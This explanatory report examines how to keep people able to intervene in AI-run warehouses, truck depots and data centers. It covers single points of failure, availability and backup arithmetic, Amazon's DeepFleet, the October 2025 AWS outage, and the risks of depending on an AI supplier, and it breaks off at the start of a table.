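# Keeping people able to intervene in AI-run warehouses, truck depots and data centers

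## How central software runs warehouses, truck depots and data centers

Large warehouses, truck depots and data centers depend on central software for most routine decisions, such as which robot fetches which shelf, what a worker picks next, which truck leaves with which trailer, and how much cooling a server hall gets. Some of that software is now AI. Employers count on the people who still work at these sites to step in when the software fails or makes a bad decision. Whether they can depends on their authority, the information they have, and how much time they have before the next decision takes effect.

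The software comes in layers, each with its own job and its own pace. A single order passes through nearly all of them.

### One order, from website to truck

Suppose a customer buys a kettle online. The retailer's business software takes the payment, checks that a warehouse has one in stock, gives the customer a delivery date and sends the order to that warehouse. Nothing physical has happened yet, and a delay of a few minutes makes almost no difference.

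The order goes to the warehouse management system, the software that records where stock is and releases orders for picking. The system lists the shelf and bin of every kettle in the building. If the evening truck leaves at eight, the system may hold the order until others for the same truck are ready. When the stock record is wrong or missing, the robots can still drive, but nobody knows what to send them for.

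Once the system releases the order, a central coordinator takes over. This software assigns tasks or routes to many machines or workers at once. In warehouses like Amazon's, people stand at stations and robots bring them movable shelves, which the industry calls pods. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of Amazon's site in Kent, Washington, where the robots are Hercules drive units, which Amazon says can lift up to 1,250 pounds. The coordinator chooses a pod that holds a kettle, a robot to carry it and a station to receive it.

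The robot's onboard controller then steers, brakes and checks for obstacles many times a second, because a machine carrying half a ton cannot wait for a distant server before it brakes. Beneath that controller, a safety layer of simple, separately certified hardware and software can stop the machine whatever the AI commands. *LUCID* (2026) describes warehouses in which edge servers, computers on or near the site, process the robots' sensor data and plan their movements jointly. This planning depends on a shared wireless network, which a passing obstruction can interrupt.

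A worker at the station takes the kettle out of the pod, and someone further along packs it. Staffing software may have set how many people work at each station, either that morning or ten minutes earlier. Amazon is one of the firms that use such software.

To assign the box to a truck, a depot system tracks which trailers are in the yard and which dock doors are free, then matches loads to trucks and drivers. A few routes use trucks with no driver aboard. The system plans hours ahead because drivers have legal limits on their working time and trucks are due at their destinations in set time slots. Mistakes at this stage develop slowly and are hard to undo, because the trailer may be two hundred miles away by the time anyone notices.

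### The data center behind the order

Nearly everything in this chain except the robot's own controller and its safety layer can run on servers in another building, often in another state. In a data center, software controls two quite different things.

A data center building draws electricity from the grid and has batteries and generators to cover an interruption. Chillers, pumps and fans carry the heat away. Building software adjusts the cooling by changing targets such as the temperature of the chilled water, and Google has let a machine-learning system choose the settings for the cooling equipment in some of its data centers. If cooling stops, the hall warms up over minutes, which gives a technician some time to respond, though not much in a hall full of AI servers.

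The control plane is the part of a computing service that starts, stops and configures the machines that do the work. If it fails, the servers already running usually carry on, so the warehouse can still look up stock. But an engineer can't start a replacement server or reverse a bad setting by the usual means. A working control plane can also do harm by sending one wrong setting to thousands of machines in seconds. An AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions in other software by itself, has more to act on in the control plane than in any other layer.

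### How fast each layer decides

The paces below are typical ones, and sites vary.

| Layer | What it decides | Usual pace | Where machine learning comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | Which warehouse fills the order, and by when | Seconds to accept an order | Forecasts of demand and delivery time |
| Warehouse management system | When to release an order, and from which bin | Minutes to hours | Forecasts; the stock record is an ordinary database |
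| Central coordinator | Which robot, which pod, which route | Seconds | Traffic forecasts and self-adjusting settings, on top of conventional search |
| Robot's own controller | Steering, braking, avoiding obstacles | Milliseconds | Vision, and lately language; the safety layer stays conventional |
| Staffing software | How many people work at which task | Minutes | Forecasts of workload |
| Depot system | Trailer, dock, truck and departure | Hours | Predicted arrival times |
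| Data center building | Cooling and power | Minutes for cooling, milliseconds for switching power | Learned cooling control at some sites |
| Control plane | Which servers run, with which settings | Seconds | Mostly fixed rules, with AI agents starting to appear |

Language models are now being built into the robots themselves. In June 2026 Amazon showed an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

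A large robot fleet goes through too many steps for people to approve each one. Klein and Jeong (2026), in *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*, recorded a mobile robot in a laboratory over nine eight-hour shifts as it supplied parts, refilled empty boxes and went to charge. Its 1,382 jobs generated 19,352 dispatch events, each recording a step that changed state or ended. The robot averaged about one event every 13 seconds, and a thousand robots at the same pace would produce about 75 a second. Any human control must therefore apply to something larger than a single step, such as a zone, a rule, a setting or the whole fleet.

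Settings are an interesting case, because software has begun to take those over too. In a dense warehouse the pod with the kettle may stand buried behind others, and robots have to dig it out. Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, describe a planner from Amazon Robotics that searches for the cheapest sequence of moves, where

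cost = α × (slides) + β × (lifts) + γ × (digs).

A slide shifts a pod to a neighboring space, while a dig sends a blocking pod to another block. When γ is low, the planner tends to use digs, which put more loaded robots into the travel lanes. When γ is high, it uses slides, which keep the lanes clear but make the requested item take longer to come out. No formula connects γ to how many pods the whole floor delivers per hour, so engineers have had to find good values by running long simulations for each site.

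The paper's method does this continuously and without an engineer. It raises and lowers the setting in a slow wave, about 52 minutes from peak to peak, measures whether throughput rises and falls with it, and gradually shifts the setting in whichever direction improves throughput. In simulation, this beat fixed settings by 5.0% on average across different floors and fleet sizes, and by 8.4% when half the stations logged off partway through a run. Throughput in the simulations took about four minutes to respond to a change in the setting. A supervisor adjusting the setting by hand would face the same lag and could easily make a second correction before the first took effect.

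### Why firms centralise

Suppose, for example, that two robots need to use an aisle ten spaces long and wide enough for only one of them. Robot A is at the west end and has to get to the east end, and robot B has to go the other way. Each moves one space per second. Going around by a parallel aisle takes 14 seconds instead of 10.

If the robots' routes don't account for each other, both robots enter the same aisle from opposite ends, because that route takes 10 seconds and the other aisle takes 14. They meet in the middle after five seconds. If B gives way, it takes another five seconds to back out, and A leaves the aisle behind it. B then starts again and arrives at second 20, so the two trips take 30 seconds in total. A coordinator with data on both trips sends B through the other aisle from the start. A then takes 10 seconds and B takes 14, for a total of 24. B's route is longer than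 the one it would take alone, but both robots arrive by second 14 instead of second 20.

In that version, one of the two robots can back out. If another robot is behind each of them, neither can, and the aisle stays blocked until some other program or a person clears it.

Real floors have hundreds or thousands of robots. Planning for all of them at once is hard, and for a long time firms mostly didn't do it. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) treats the task as a vehicle routing problem, which means deciding which stretches of the map each robot should travel, and when, to get all the jobs done. The computation grows so quickly that solving routes and schedule together is practical only for fairly small fleets. Larger systems can work out the routes first and the schedule second, then repeat.

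Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* explains that the company's path planner handled robots one at a time and ignored how they affected each other, because optimising every path together would have taken far too long. The researchers kept that planner and built a model to forecast congestion, defined as the extra time a robot needs compared with crossing an empty floor. The model forecast the next 60 seconds, about the length of a typical trip, in six steps, so that each robot's planner could steer around expected congestion. In simulations based on real robot movements, the forecasts raised throughput in sortation centers by 4.4% and cut the error in estimated travel times by 30% to 40%.

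Planning routes for the whole fleet together is becoming feasible. *Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges* (MAPF stands for multi-agent path finding) treats the fleet as a mass to move from one set of places to another. For the largest problems, it first computes a quick, rough estimate of where robots are likely to travel, then solves the exact problem only along the busiest corridors in that estimate. The resulting plan is within 10% of the best possible one for more than a thousand robots. Khan (2026), in *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots*, presents the approach as near-optimal routing at the scale of a fulfillment center.

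A central coordinator may only assign jobs, or it may also share a traffic forecast, or it may fix every robot's path. The more a site relies on the coordinator, the less a robot can usefully do when the coordinator stops sending messages.

There is a reasonable case for limiting central control. Research on crowded robots at Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, suggests that simple local rules for navigation may be enough, at least up to certain densities. The 4.4% gain from Amazon's forecasts is also smaller than the two-robot example might suggest, but it measures only the value of better routes. Even if robots never got in each other's way, a warehouse would still need one program to assign jobs, because otherwise two robots could go to fetch the same item. The density result may matter most for a site that has lost its coordinator, because local rules might keep some of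 the work going with fewer robots on the floor.

### DeepFleet

Amazon's DeepFleet is the best-documented attempt to use large AI models in this central software, and it also shows how hard it is to tell from outside what such a model controls. Amazon announced it in mid-2025, along with the deployment of its millionth robot in a network of more than 300 facilities. The company compared DeepFleet to an intelligent traffic management system for a congested city.

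DeepFleet is a family of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data so that engineers can adapt them to many tasks. It learns by predicting what robots will do next, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, gives two reasons why Amazon doesn't simply simulate the robots, even though it knows exactly what algorithms they run. First, simulating a couple of thousand robots accurately, faster than real time, would take too much computing, and the fleet already uses all the available computing time to improve its plans. Second, Amazon regards predicting positions as practice for a model that might later learn to direct traffic once it has learned how traffic flows.

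*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes models trained on production records from storage floors, where robots carry pods, and sortation floors, where they carry packages. The paper represents a warehouse floor as a network of points with permitted moves between them. At any moment each robot has a position, heading, goal and load status, and it can drive forward, turn, load or unload, or wait. The goals come from "a centralized coordinator", which the paper takes as given.

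The researchers built four designs, which differ mainly in how much of the floor the model receives as input and in what form. They tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training. Each model predicted the robots' movements over the next 60 seconds, and the researchers compared the predictions with what actually happened.

| Design | What the model takes in | Parameters | Training data | Position error | Congestion error |
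|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot's recent moves, the 30 nearest robots, nearby objects and floor points | 97 million | about 5 million robot-hours | 8.68 m | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's recent moves and the whole floor | 840 million | about 700,000 robot-hours | 16.11 m | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as a picture, one pixel per location | 900 million | about 3 million robot-hours | 25.02 m | 186.56% |
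| Graph-floor | The whole floor as a network of points | 13 million | about 2 million robot-hours | 10.75 m | 14.22% |

Position error is the average distance between the predicted path and the real one, after allowing for differences in timing. For congestion the paper takes the share of travel time that robots lose to each other,

(actual travel time − travel time on an empty floor) ÷ actual travel time,

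and reports how far the predicted share lay from the real one. In the two-robot example above, separate routes lose a third of the time by this measure, (30 − 20) ÷ 30, and the shared plan loses a sixth.

The robot-centric model did best overall, though the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots load and unload. The image-floor model failed, predicting that robots would jump long distances from one second to the next. This ranking is only rough because the models differ greatly in size and training data, and the paper says the varying sizes make direct comparison difficult. With an average error of almost nine meters, even the best model is not much use for predicting where a given robot will be in a minute. It predicts the amount of congestion far better, which is what a traffic planner needs.

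The robot-centric model proposes an action for every robot, and ordinary code then applies the proposals one by one. A robot waits if another has already reserved the space ahead of it. This bears on safety because the learned model cannot change that rule, at least in the paper's simulations.

The paper reports how accurately the models predict, but it reports no trial on a working warehouse floor. The 10% improvement does not come from this paper. Congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling are described as intended uses of the models, and the conclusion mentions further work toward applications in Amazon's warehouses.

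The 10% figure is Amazon's own, and the company describes it in different ways. In the announcement, Amazon says DeepFleet "will coordinate" the robots and improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Durham writes of a 10% gain in the efficiency of robot deployments, which may not be the same measure. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, writes in the present tense that DeepFleet coordinates thousands of drive units and cuts their travel time by 10%. None of the three descriptions includes a baseline, a number of sites or a method of measurement.

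DeepFleet's role on live floors is just as uncertain. Durham writes early in the article that it can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but by the end writes that the models are "initially" predicting congestion and that assigning robots to particular retrieval tasks is a longer-term goal. Perhaps the most likely reading is that in August 2025 DeepFleet supplied forecasts to planning software, which still made the assignments. It may do more by now. Amazon's announcements also go out of date quickly. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025, but a note added to the page in February 2026 says that Amazon no longer uses it in its operations.

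If DeepFleet only forecasts traffic, staff could switch it off and the floor would run somewhat slower. If it assigns the work, switching it off might leave a thousand robots with nothing to do, unless an older program could take over. The announcements don't make clear which it does, so a site manager who buys a similar product should ask the supplier.

### In the loop, on the loop, and overriding

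Three terms describe what a person can do about decisions like these.

A system has a human in the loop when an action must wait for a person's decision. Greenawalt describes Project Eluna as an AI model that helps warehouse operators make better-informed decisions. It has a human in the loop as long as it only makes suggestions and nothing happens until an operator acts on them. At a depot, a dispatcher might have to confirm each pairing of truck and trailer before the driver receives it. In a data center, an engineer might have to approve an AI agent's change to a server's configuration before the control plane applies it. All of these actions can wait a few minutes for a person, unlike a robot's braking.

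With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In a warehouse, a floor supervisor watches a live map of the robots and can press a button to halt one zone. At a truck depot, a yard controller lets software assign the dock doors but can freeze the assignments when trailers start to queue. In a data center, an operator watches the automatic cooling and can return it to fixed temperatures. This arrangement can handle far more decisions than a person could approve, but it depends on that person noticing a problem in time.

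An override is a person's decision that replaces the system's. For example, a warehouse manager might keep four people at packing when the software assigns them to picking, a dispatcher might hold the eight o'clock truck for a late pallet, or a data center technician might start a second chiller that the software had left off. Overriding the system requires more knowledge than stopping it. Someone who halts a zone only needs to see that something is wrong, but the dispatcher who holds the truck has to know what is on the pallet, how much longer the driver can legally drive, and whether the next depot will take the load late.

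## Finding the single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component, supplier or person whose loss stops the whole operation. For example, a dispatcher who wants to hold a truck has to log in to the depot system, which needs a network, a server and a stock record, and the driver needs a working phone. If any of these is missing, the dispatcher has the authority to hold the truck but no way to do it. Most single points of failure are ordinary things that nobody thinks about until they fail, so finding them takes a deliberate search.

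### Mapping an hour of work

The search can start with someone walking the floor during one ordinary hour and writing down everything that people and machines use, such as the scanners, the screens at the picking stations, the robots, the label printers and the dock doors. They then trace what each item needs in order to work, and what that needs in turn. A scanner needs the site's wireless network, the warehouse management system and a worker's login. The login needs an identity service, which checks who people are and what they may do, and which may run in a cloud provider's data center several states away. They stop tracing a dependency when they reach something already on the list, or something nobody at the company controls, such as the electricity grid.

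For each entry, the person drawing the map asks what stops without it, and how soon. A robot floor that depends fully on its central coordinator stops within seconds of losing it. Losing the retailer's business software may make no difference for an hour, because the warehouse management system already holds an hour of released work. Asking pickers and shift leads helps, because they may know, for instance, that every station on the east side prints through one old computer under a desk.

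People and suppliers go on the map too. If only one engineer can restart the coordinator, the site depends on that engineer being awake and reachable. Staff turnover makes this worse. *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future*, an MIT field study (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025), includes an interview with a retailer's human resources director who feared that knowledge of warehouse operations would be lost with automation, and wondered what would happen if the site had to go back to manual work. Another interviewee said that busy facilities rehearse failures only once a year, and that many workers leave after a few months without ever taking part.

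Repair needs its own map of dependencies. Engineers fixing a failed coordinator use administrator accounts, a console for restarting servers, a chat channel, written procedures and the supplier's support line, and ordinary picking may use none of these. A good map of a site's normal work can therefore leave out most of what people need to step in.

The last step is to compare each backup with the component it backs up, looking for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables both. The entries below are typical of a warehouse with a depot attached.

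| An hour of work needs | What stops without it | Usual backup | Fault the two may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Everything, once the batteries run out | Diesel generator | One switch connects both to the building |
| Internet link | Anything in the cloud, often including stock lookup | A link from another telecom company | Both cables run through the same duct |
| Site wireless network | Contact between robots and coordinator | Spare access points | One controller configures all of them |
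| Logins | New sessions, and any command that needs a supervisor | Emergency accounts | The same identity service checks both |
| Stock record | Picking | A live copy | A wrong entry reaches the copy within seconds |
| Central coordinator | Robot work | A standby server | The same software version, with the same bug |
| AI model from a supplier | Forecasts, or an AI agent's work | A rival product | Both products call the same model |
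| The engineer who can restart the coordinator | Recovery | A deputy | Both get their alerts through one chat service |

Power and networks are the usual single points of failure. A spare internet link is useless if its router has no electricity, and Rodríguez García and colleagues warn that losing either power or the network can make the other's backup ineffective. Security software is easier to overlook. In 2024 a fault in CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers, and a standby server running the same product would probably have crashed along with the main one.

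Identical warehouses are quicker to repair but more likely to fail together. The MIT study recommends using the same equipment, wiring and settings at all of a company's warehouses so that any technician can fix any site, which seems right for a jammed conveyor. But it also warns that one flawed update to a robot fleet could disrupt several facilities, and identical sites are the ones exposed to this. A company can reduce that risk and still keep repairs quick by updating one site a few days before the rest.

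### Five kinds of disruption

A map only has what its makers thought of, so it is worth checking against a list that other people drew up. The MIT researchers sort the disruptions of highly automated warehouses into five kinds:

- Cyberattacks, including ransomware. A former engineer at a robot maker described the worst case as an attacker who breaks into the supplier and reaches its customers through the channel it uses for maintenance.
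- Technology sabotage, meaning deliberate damage. One interviewee said an employee could break a robot as an excuse not to work.
- Technology failures, such as software bugs, bad data, faulty sensors and battery fires.
- Power and network outages. A consumer goods company had stopped work at two warehouses within a year, one after freezing rain destroyed the grid connection and the other after it lost the internet.
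- Human-machine interaction, which covers collisions between people and robots and also untrained workers who improvise around a fault and damage the equipment.

The study places 26 vulnerabilities under these headings. It draws on more than 40 experts, five site visits and over 200 articles, and it links vulnerabilities to disruptions partly by noting which ones interviewees mentioned together. This method is good for finding omissions in a map but poor for ranking the entries, since it doesn't measure how often each kind of disruption happens or what it costs. A later journal review by some of the same researchers, *Managing technology-related disruptions and vulnerabilities in highly automated warehouse systems* (Rodríguez-García, Kembro and colleagues, 2025), keeps the five kinds, raises the number of vulnerabilities to 48 and finds that the literature's coverage of ways to manage these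 risks is uneven.

Some of the worst single points of failure are part of the building's design. A retail executive told the MIT team that any failure in dense storage, where robots run over a grid of stacked containers, means a complete stop. Without power and a network, workers may be unable to reach the stock at all, even if the site has spare servers.

*Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of The Future*, a short summary for managers from MIT's Warehouse of the Future Initiative, suggests keeping three copies of the warehouse management system, one on a local host, one on the company's own server and one in the cloud. Some pharmaceutical companies already do this. The summary also suggests links from different telecom providers and a manual fallback. The extra copies add less protection the more faults they share, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the benefit.

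### Availability arithmetic

Availability is the share of time a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% availability is down for 8.8 of them. Suppose picking needs five such services at once, namely power, the site network, the internet link, the warehouse management system and the coordinator. If they fail independently, all five work together for

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

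of the year. The remaining 0.5% comes to about 44 hours. Every supplier has kept its promise, and the floor has still stood idle for nearly two days.

One weak service can cause more downtime than several good ones combined. If the internet link is available only 99% of the time and the other four services stay at 99.9%, total downtime rises to about 122 hours a year. Making any one of those four perfect would cut that by less than nine hours.

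Backups, by contrast, reduce downtime. One copy of a service with 99% availability is down for about 88 hours a year. With two copies that fail independently, the service stops only when both are down, which is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures hit both copies. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. Shared failures take up 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the year. Each copy also has failures of its own, for 0.009 of the year, and these coincide by chance for 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. Together,

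(0.001 + 0.000081) × 8,760 ≈ 9.5 hours.

That is more than ten times the downtime of two independent copies, and almost all of it comes from the shared faults. Adding a third copy with the same faults would cut downtime by about 40 minutes a year. Halving the share of failures that hit both copies, from a tenth to a twentieth, would cut it by more than four hours. So before a warehouse pays for a third copy of its management system, it should probably check whether all the copies install updates on the same night.

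The tenth is an assumption, and few sites have enough failures on record to estimate their own figure. The sums also count every hour of downtime equally, though forty-four hours might be hundreds of short interruptions that nobody remembers or one lost weekend in December. Finally, they assume that a service comes back when its own fault ends, which proved badly wrong at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025.

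### The AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025

Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, AWS's database service. AWS promises 99.99% availability for the more protected form of DynamoDB, according to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* That allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. On the night of October 19, DynamoDB in Northern Virginia was unreachable for nearly three hours, and the disruption that followed lasted until the next afternoon. TechSpot reported that Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports from 60 countries.

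The sequence comes from AWS's own report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and all times are Pacific. The disruption began with DNS, the internet's address book, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB's name has to lead to a large and changing set of load balancers, the machines that spread incoming requests over many servers. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, so it uses software to update them. One program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should take. Three other programs, the enactors, copy the plans into DNS. They run independently in three separate groups of data centers so that any of them can do the job alone. AWS uses a single plan for the whole region because that makes capacity easier to manage.

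The plan numbers in this retelling are invented. One enactor picked up plan 100, checked once at the start that it was newer than the plan in use, and began copying it to one address after another. This enactor ran unusually slowly and had to retry several addresses. Meanwhile the planner produced newer plans, up to plan 150, and a faster enactor quickly copied plan 150 to every address. When the faster enactor finished, it started a cleanup that deletes plans much older than the current one. At that moment the slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and wrote plan 100 over plan 150, because its check was long out of date and didn't prevent this. The cleanup then deleted plan 100 as obsolete, and every address in it disappeared from the live record.

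Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes overlap in an unlucky order. A single enactor with no backups could not have failed this way, though it could have failed in other ways.

The deletion also left the record in a state that none of the three enactors could update, so the redundancy didn't help and people had to repair the record. By 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the failure began, engineers had traced it to DNS. By 1:15, temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools the engineers needed for the remaining work. They had restored the full record by 2:25, and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes as their computers dropped the old, empty entry.

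AWS still needed nearly twelve more hours to get its server rental service, EC2, back to normal. The program that manages the physical servers, DropletWorkflow Manager, holds a lease on each one, a temporary claim that it must renew every few minutes by checking the server's state. Those checks relied on DynamoDB. Servers already running for customers stayed healthy, but their leases expired one after another, and AWS can't start anything new on a server without a lease.

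When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases on a huge number of servers at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. The manager was running at full load but making no progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established recovery procedure for this, so they tried several remedies, careful not to make the problem worse. At 4:14 AM they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

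Network settings then backed up, so many new servers started but had no working connection for hours. Automatic health checks marked some healthy load balancers as faulty, repeatedly taking them out of service and putting them back. The extra load slowed the health checks and triggered an automatic failover, which removed more working capacity. At 9:36 engineers switched that failover off, and the connection errors stopped. EC2 was fully back at 1:50 PM. Some customers' Redshift data warehouses stayed down until about four the next morning because their automatic repair needed new servers.

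The failed logins are perhaps the most worrying part for anyone who wants people to be able to intervene. Until 1:25 AM, many customers had trouble signing in to the console they use to manage their servers. Some had the same trouble in regions outside Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region couldn't run queries with one common type of login, because a defect in Redshift sent a lookup to Northern Virginia wherever the customer was. A company that kept its backup in Oregon, as advised, could still have been locked out of it. Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though changes from Northern Virginia took a long time to reach them.

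AWS's support site had a backup too, and it moved to another region as designed. But a program that supplies account details started returning wrong data, which blocked legitimate customers from opening or reading support cases. The designers had set up the site to skip that program if it didn't respond, but hadn't planned for it to respond with wrong data.

AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. Evidently it could run DynamoDB without them for a while. It also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can lose when health checks fail, add a test of the server manager's recovery, and improve how it slows incoming work when queues grow. Gergely points out that the report leaves out why one enactor ran so slowly and whether anything similar had happened before. Without that information,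 an outsider can't tell how unlikely the event was.

### What stopped in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon runs its own parcel business on AWS, and news reports suggest that the outage disrupted work in its warehouses. GeekWire found customers whose orders had not left the warehouse. It also found a worker in an online forum for Amazon warehouse staff who described a first full day of downtime, with ten hours spent on standby in case the system came back. AfroTech, citing CNBC, reported that warehouse staff and delivery drivers lost access to internal tools and that the site outside sellers use to manage their business went offline.

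This evidence is thin, because GeekWire relied on posts from people it doesn't name and one idle shift shows little about a network of hundreds of buildings. If the worker's account is right, the stoppage lasted more than three times as long as DynamoDB's own failure. A warehouse would have been stopped that long if it had to wait for the whole chain to recover. AWS reports that the running servers stayed healthy throughout, but they may not have helped if their software needed DynamoDB or something else that was still recovering.

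An AWS outage in December 2021 kept drivers from getting routes or packages, according to four people familiar with the situation cited in *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc* (Soper, 2021). Data Center Dynamics reported that warehouse scanners stopped working. Managers sent some workers to an early lunch, then gave them floors to sweep or offered them unpaid time off. Amazon confirmed that the outage had affected its logistics but would not disclose how many warehouses were involved. The workers were present and willing to work, but apparently had little useful to do without the central software.

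### What carries over to AI

The planner and the enactors were conventional automation, following rules that people had written. No AI made a decision in this outage, so it was not an AI failure. The later AWS disruption involving Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, is closer to one.

Some of this mechanism would work the same way in a system run by AI. The slow enactor checked the situation once and took a long time to act, and by then the situation had changed. An AI agent that reads a server's settings, works on the problem for ten minutes and then applies its change can make the same mistake. The remedy in both cases is to repeat the check at the moment of writing. The three enactors shared a flaw because they ran the same code, and three copies of one AI model will tend to make the same error when they receive the same misleading data. A warehouse's queue could also collapse, as the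 one in Virginia did, if a thousand robots requested work from a restarted coordinator in the same second.

Other parts of the AWS comparison are weaker. The AWS failure was immediately obvious because every new connection failed. A learned coordinator that decides badly may send out assignments that look reasonable while throughput drops by a few percent, and staff could take days to agree that anything is wrong. AWS engineers could also trace the fault to a sequence of steps and correct it. A trained model may have no single faulty step to find, and retraining it on the bad case doesn't guarantee that it will handle the next one correctly.

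The outage also provides little evidence about how well people supervise AI. The engineers were repairing something that had plainly broken. They didn't have to judge whether a confidently stated recommendation was wrong, which is harder and which people often do badly.

### The AI supplier as a dependency

A warehouse that uses a large AI model rarely runs the model on its own computers. The supplier runs it in a data center, and the warehouse, or software the warehouse has bought, sends it requests over the internet. As Tech Policy Press points out, customers therefore have access to the model but no copy of it. They can lose that access for reasons unrelated to the servers.

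On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The letter said Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes how the order led to a shutdown for all users, because Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many people. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order.

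A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary and says it disrupted customers everywhere because the models were already in use. At the end of June the department allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, says both models returned on July 1.

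That is 19 days, enough to reduce a service's availability for the year to about 95% even if its computers never fail. Extra data centers would not have helped, because the legal order applied to the models wherever they ran, and there was no technical fault for engineers to repair. In the table of dependencies, a second region from the same AI supplier counts as a backup against fire and floods but not against a legal order.

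A second supplier would probably have helped in June 2026, because the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, according to an analysis that Lawfare published while the order was in force. But a second American supplier is subject to the same law, and the law firm Spencer Fane treats the episode as proof that the government can take a deployed commercial model offline. Conner adds that the administration has not published its framework for such decisions, so customers can't look up which models it covers. A site might do better with an older model from the same supplier, if someone has tested the site's software with it, or with a smaller model stored on the site's own servers.

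How much this matters depends on the job. If the model drafts a weekly staffing plan, a manager can write one by hand for 19 days. An AI agent that handles routine server changes is harder to replace, especially if the engineers who used to make those changes have moved to other jobs. Many sites won't know which case applies to them, because the model is built into another company's product. The buyer has to ask that company which model the product calls, what the product does when the model doesn't respond, and whether anyone has tested that.

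### When a second supplier is worth the cost

Removing a single point of failure costs money every year, and the saving comes rarely or never. A rough test is to compare

yearly cost of the backup with hours of downtime avoided × cost of a stopped hour.

Suppose each hour of downtime costs a warehouse $20,000 in lost profit, idle wages and late fees, and that a tenth of failures hit both the main service and its backup. An internet link with 99% availability is down for about 88 hours a year, and adding a second link cuts that to 9.5. This saves 78 hours, or nearly $1.6 million, a year, so a second link is worth buying at almost any price.

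A second supplier for the central coordinator is harder to justify. If the present one has 99.9% availability, a backup avoids about eight hours of downtime a year, worth about $158,000. But it requires another license, work to connect it to the same robots and stock record, and training for the people who use it. If these cost $500,000 a year, the backup pays for itself only when a stopped hour costs more than about $63,000.

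The calculation so far leaves out the rare long failure, such as a supplier that goes bankrupt or loses its service for ten days. If that happens once in 20 years, it adds an average of 12 hours a year, or $240,000, and the second supplier still costs slightly more than it saves. If it happens once in five years, it adds $960,000 a year, and the second supplier saves more than it costs. Nobody has good data on which rate is more accurate. The more pessimistic guess is better for a small supplier with one large customer and little cash.

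Published losses give some idea of scale. Rodríguez García and colleagues cite a fault in the warehouse management system of ASOS, a British clothing retailer, that made much of its stock unavailable to customers and cost an estimated $25 million in sales. They also cite a fire that began when three robots collided at a warehouse of Ocado, the British online grocer. Ocado cancelled about 300,000 orders, lost an estimated £35 million in sales, and had roughly £20 million in additional operating losses, write-offs and other costs. The sales figures overstate the financial harm, because lost sales are larger than lost profit and some customers come back the next week. A second software supplier would not have stopped the fire, and a second management system at ASOS would have helped only if its stock record did not contain the same error.

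A second supplier can also add risk. One of the MIT interviewees complained that certain warehouse technologies don't work with others. Every connection between two products is another thing that can break, and each supplier usually wants remote access for maintenance. Rodríguez-García and colleagues list the growing number of technology suppliers among the reasons automated warehouses have become vulnerable to cyberattacks.

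Spending on backups tends to help most when it goes to cheap items: another network link by a different route, administrator accounts that don't need the usual identity service, a second engineer who knows how to do the restart, and an hourly copy of the stock list on a computer in the building. For the coordinator, an older and simpler program that assigns work to fewer robots may be a better backup than a rival product, provided it doesn't share the main program's code or servers. AI models are a partial exception, because many suppliers charge by use and an idle second contract costs little. The main expense is testing the second model on the site's own tasks each time either supplier changes its version, and without those tests the site doesn't know whether the backup will work.

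## Choosing which decisions need a person

A site has to settle which of the software's decisions need a person. Nobody can approve every move a warehouse robot makes, but few managers would let a program scrap a truckload of medicine without a person's approval. Thousands of decisions fall between these extremes, and many sites keep the supplier's settings instead of working out which of them need a person.

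### From advice to free action

The main arrangements differ in how much the software does before a person has a say.

| Arrangement | Example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
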